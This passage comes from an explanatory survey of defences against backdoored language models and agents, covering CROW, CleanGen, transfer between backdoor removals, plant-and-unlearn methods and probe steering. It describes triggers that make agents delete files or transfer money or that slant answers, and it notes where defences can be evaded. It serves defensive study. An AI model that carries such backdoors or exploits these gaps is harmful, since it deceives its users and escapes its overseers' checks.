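| CleanGen | Alpaca-7B, sentiment | 35% | 26% | 2% |
| CleanGen | Alpaca-2-7B, favoured brand | 20% | 0% | 0% |

One of the five attacks used to test CROW was adapted from Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection. In the 13-billion-parameter model, CROW cut this attack's success rate from 81.7% to 0.8%, while clean fine-tuning cut it only to 51.8%. CROW did slightly less well on backdoors that made the same model refuse requests, reducing their average success rate from 90.1% to 7.0%. These tests therefore show no sign that backdoors that slant a model's answers are harder to repair than those that make it refuse.

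However, the slanted models that Min and colleagues repaired were not very stealthy. Before repair, the Llama-2-7B versions averaged 2.5 out of 10 on a standard test of helpfulness, with one at 1.0. CROW raised the average to 3.8, and clean fine-tuning raised it to 5.3. An attacker who wanted to slant a newspaper's summaries would need a model that did its normal job much better, and that model's backdoor might disturb the layers less.

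CROW also needs a good choice of α. At the initial setting, one refusal backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time, and raising α brought this below 3%. The researchers could see that the first setting was too weak because they had the trigger. A defender without the trigger would see a model that behaved normally, and might well stop there. Min and colleagues haven't tested CROW against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to keep the layers consistent.

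CleanGen preserved quality better. The Alpaca model with the sentiment backdoor scored 5.1 out of 10 with or without the defence, though generating each token took 1.5 times as long. But with its threshold of 20, CleanGen could miss a subtle slant made up entirely of plausible words. In the earlier example of the summary beginning "The fire was", the slanted model gave "contained" a probability of 0.4 and the unpoisoned model gave it 0.1. That is a suspicion score of 4, so the word would pass. Yan and colleagues' backdoor must have relied on less natural word choices, because even a threshold of 50 cut its success to 4%.

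Finding a suitable reference model may also be difficult. The reference can be weaker than the suspect model and can even have its own backdoor, as long as the same attacker didn't plant both. In tests with a compromised reference, attack success stayed at 5% or less, but these tests didn't include the sentiment backdoor. The reference must also divide text into the same tokens as the suspect. Models that do so often come from the same family, so they may share a poisoned ancestor.

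### Removing one backdoor to weaken the others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether training a model to ignore one trigger also makes it ignore others. They used six models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching to French or German
- continuing the text in a positive or negative tone
- writing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

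Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time, then added each of the other triggers to 1,000 unused texts and checked the next 25 tokens. Software checked for the language, the fixed sentence or the capitals, and a classifier judged the tone. A control model received the same amount of training without any triggers.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The control training left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Removing other classes of backdoor hardly affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors in any of the models, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed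 sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

To explain the pattern, they measured how far each removal changed the activity of every component in the model. For a text containing trigger b, let dₗ(b) be the change at component l after removing backdoor b itself, and dₗ(b′) the change after removing a different one. The distance between the two removals is

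D = Σ |dₗ(b′) − dₗ(b)|

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A removal that changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a distance of 0.2 from the French one. A removal that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 has a distance of 1.1. The first should be much more likely to disable the French backdoor. In the real models, a backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then faded quickly.

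Each d measures the size of a change but not its direction, so two removals could alter the same component equally strongly in opposite ways and still have a distance of zero. A defender also can't calculate D for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires both the trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

### Results for the sentiment pair

The two sentiment backdoors are meta-backdoors, so they are the closest to a slant. The table uses rank correlation to show how well the distance predicted their survival when other backdoors were removed. A correlation of 1 means a greater distance always went with a higher success rate after the removal, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

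| Model | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, sentiment backdoors followed the general rule closely. The relationship was weaker in the Gaperon models, whose original developers had planted the two language backdoors during pretraining. The smaller Gaperon model had also barely learned the negative backdoor. These correlations show when a sentiment backdoor is likely to fade, but not how much of it a typical removal would eliminate.

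A further test suggests that defenders can't rely on this transfer. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive backdoor's trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive one, although removing the positive one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to this particular pair of backdoors, not to the new trigger.

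The sentiment payloads were also blunt. One triggered continuation begins "It is an absolute disaster", which is obviously not balanced reporting. All the main triggers were odd phrases in the middle of normal text, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd phrases. A summariser can't learn to ignore company names in the same way, because accurate summaries depend on them.

### Planting a known backdoor in order to remove it

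These results suggest a defence in which the owner of a suspect model plants their own backdoor and then removes it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B acting as an agent with access to files, email and bank accounts. Each payload was a fixed harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The triggers were more natural than Bouger's: a place name, a range of network addresses, a language, or a formal style of writing.

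Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The first survived intact in 15% and partially in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the first backdoor's trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

The original action never survived intact when both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two place names, but it could survive when the types differed. Huang and colleagues had trained the agents to write a short phrase acknowledging the trigger before acting, with the same phrase for all triggers of a given type. Training on the second backdoor may therefore have overwritten what followed the phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

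Training the agent to unlearn the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the original backdoors that had survived so far. This worked best when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task. In that case, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by an average of four percentage points. When the agent instead learned to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, the success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

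An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of the originals. Unlearning the added backdoor still brought the originals below a 5% success rate in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning that backdoor disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors.

Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired agent with a tool that estimates, at each layer, which words the internal activity is pushing the model to write. Before the repair, the agent transferred money when it saw certain network addresses. Afterward, it behaved normally on the same addresses, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the top candidates at intermediate layers. The agent had shown similar traces before it was repaired, on harmless addresses that never set off the transfer, so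 the traces don't prove that the backdoor could still act. But the repair clearly hadn't returned the model to its original state.

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes a related method that uses planted backdoors to find which parts of a model to repair. It requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for components that change in all of them. The defender then suppresses those components and briefly fine-tunes the model on normal tasks to restore its quality. The researchers tested this on backdoors that made the model alter the content of its answers, refuse requests or add dangerous code.

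Antipov describes another method, which has to be in place before the poisoned training begins. It adds separate blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests this cut attack success from almost 100% to between 0 and 10%. The method could suit a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust, but it can't help someone who downloads a model that already contains the backdoor.

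### Steering with a probe

If a probe can detect that a backdoor is about to act, pushing the model's internal activity the other way might stop it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions Anthropic published for its sleeper-agent probes, and steered the models along it during text generation.

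Steering the model in a direction built without the trigger worked no better than steering it in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender who had the trigger could instead train the model to ignore it. These results cover switching off backdoors in general, with no separate figure for backdoors that slant the model's answers.

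The failure is compatible with Anthropic's success in detection, because activity along a direction can rise whenever a backdoor is about to act, even if that activity doesn't cause the action. In Anthropic's tests, one random direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost as well as the probe.

Harabor and colleagues also found that steering can make a model's written answers worse even when the model still picks the right options on multiple-choice tests. A newspaper would therefore have to read a steered summariser's summaries before trusting this kind of repair.

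### When a repair only hides the backdoor

Researchers measured every success rate in these experiments by trying the known trigger before and after the repair. A real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and other ways of checking are unreliable. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which compares detection methods on a range of attacks, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A defender may therefore know that a model is suspect but be unable to tell whether a repair has worked.

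The danger is greatest with methods, such as adversarial training, that reward good behaviour on whatever prompts the defender tries. Research on unlearning dangerous knowledge suggests a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors.

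A defender can get some evidence of whether a repair works by first planting a harmless slant with a known trigger. For the newspaper, this might be a preference for an invented company. If the planted slant survives the repair, the unknown one probably has too. If the planted slant is gone, that is weaker evidence that the unknown one is also gone. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, unlearning completely stopped the known backdoor in 37 of 40 runs and cut its success rate to at most 2% in the other three, but the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in five of the 40.

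The defender should then fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on something unrelated and test for the planted slant again. A model repaired with pirate training would have passed the first test but failed this one. Rerunning the name-swapping test on the repaired model would also help.

In most of these studies, a backdoor that still worked on 4% of triggered requests would count as removed. That rate would hardly matter if the backdoor only slanted the model's answers, but an agent that transfers money on one triggered request in 25 is still dangerous. Its owner would do better to restrict what the agent can do without approval, or replace the model with one whose training history is known.
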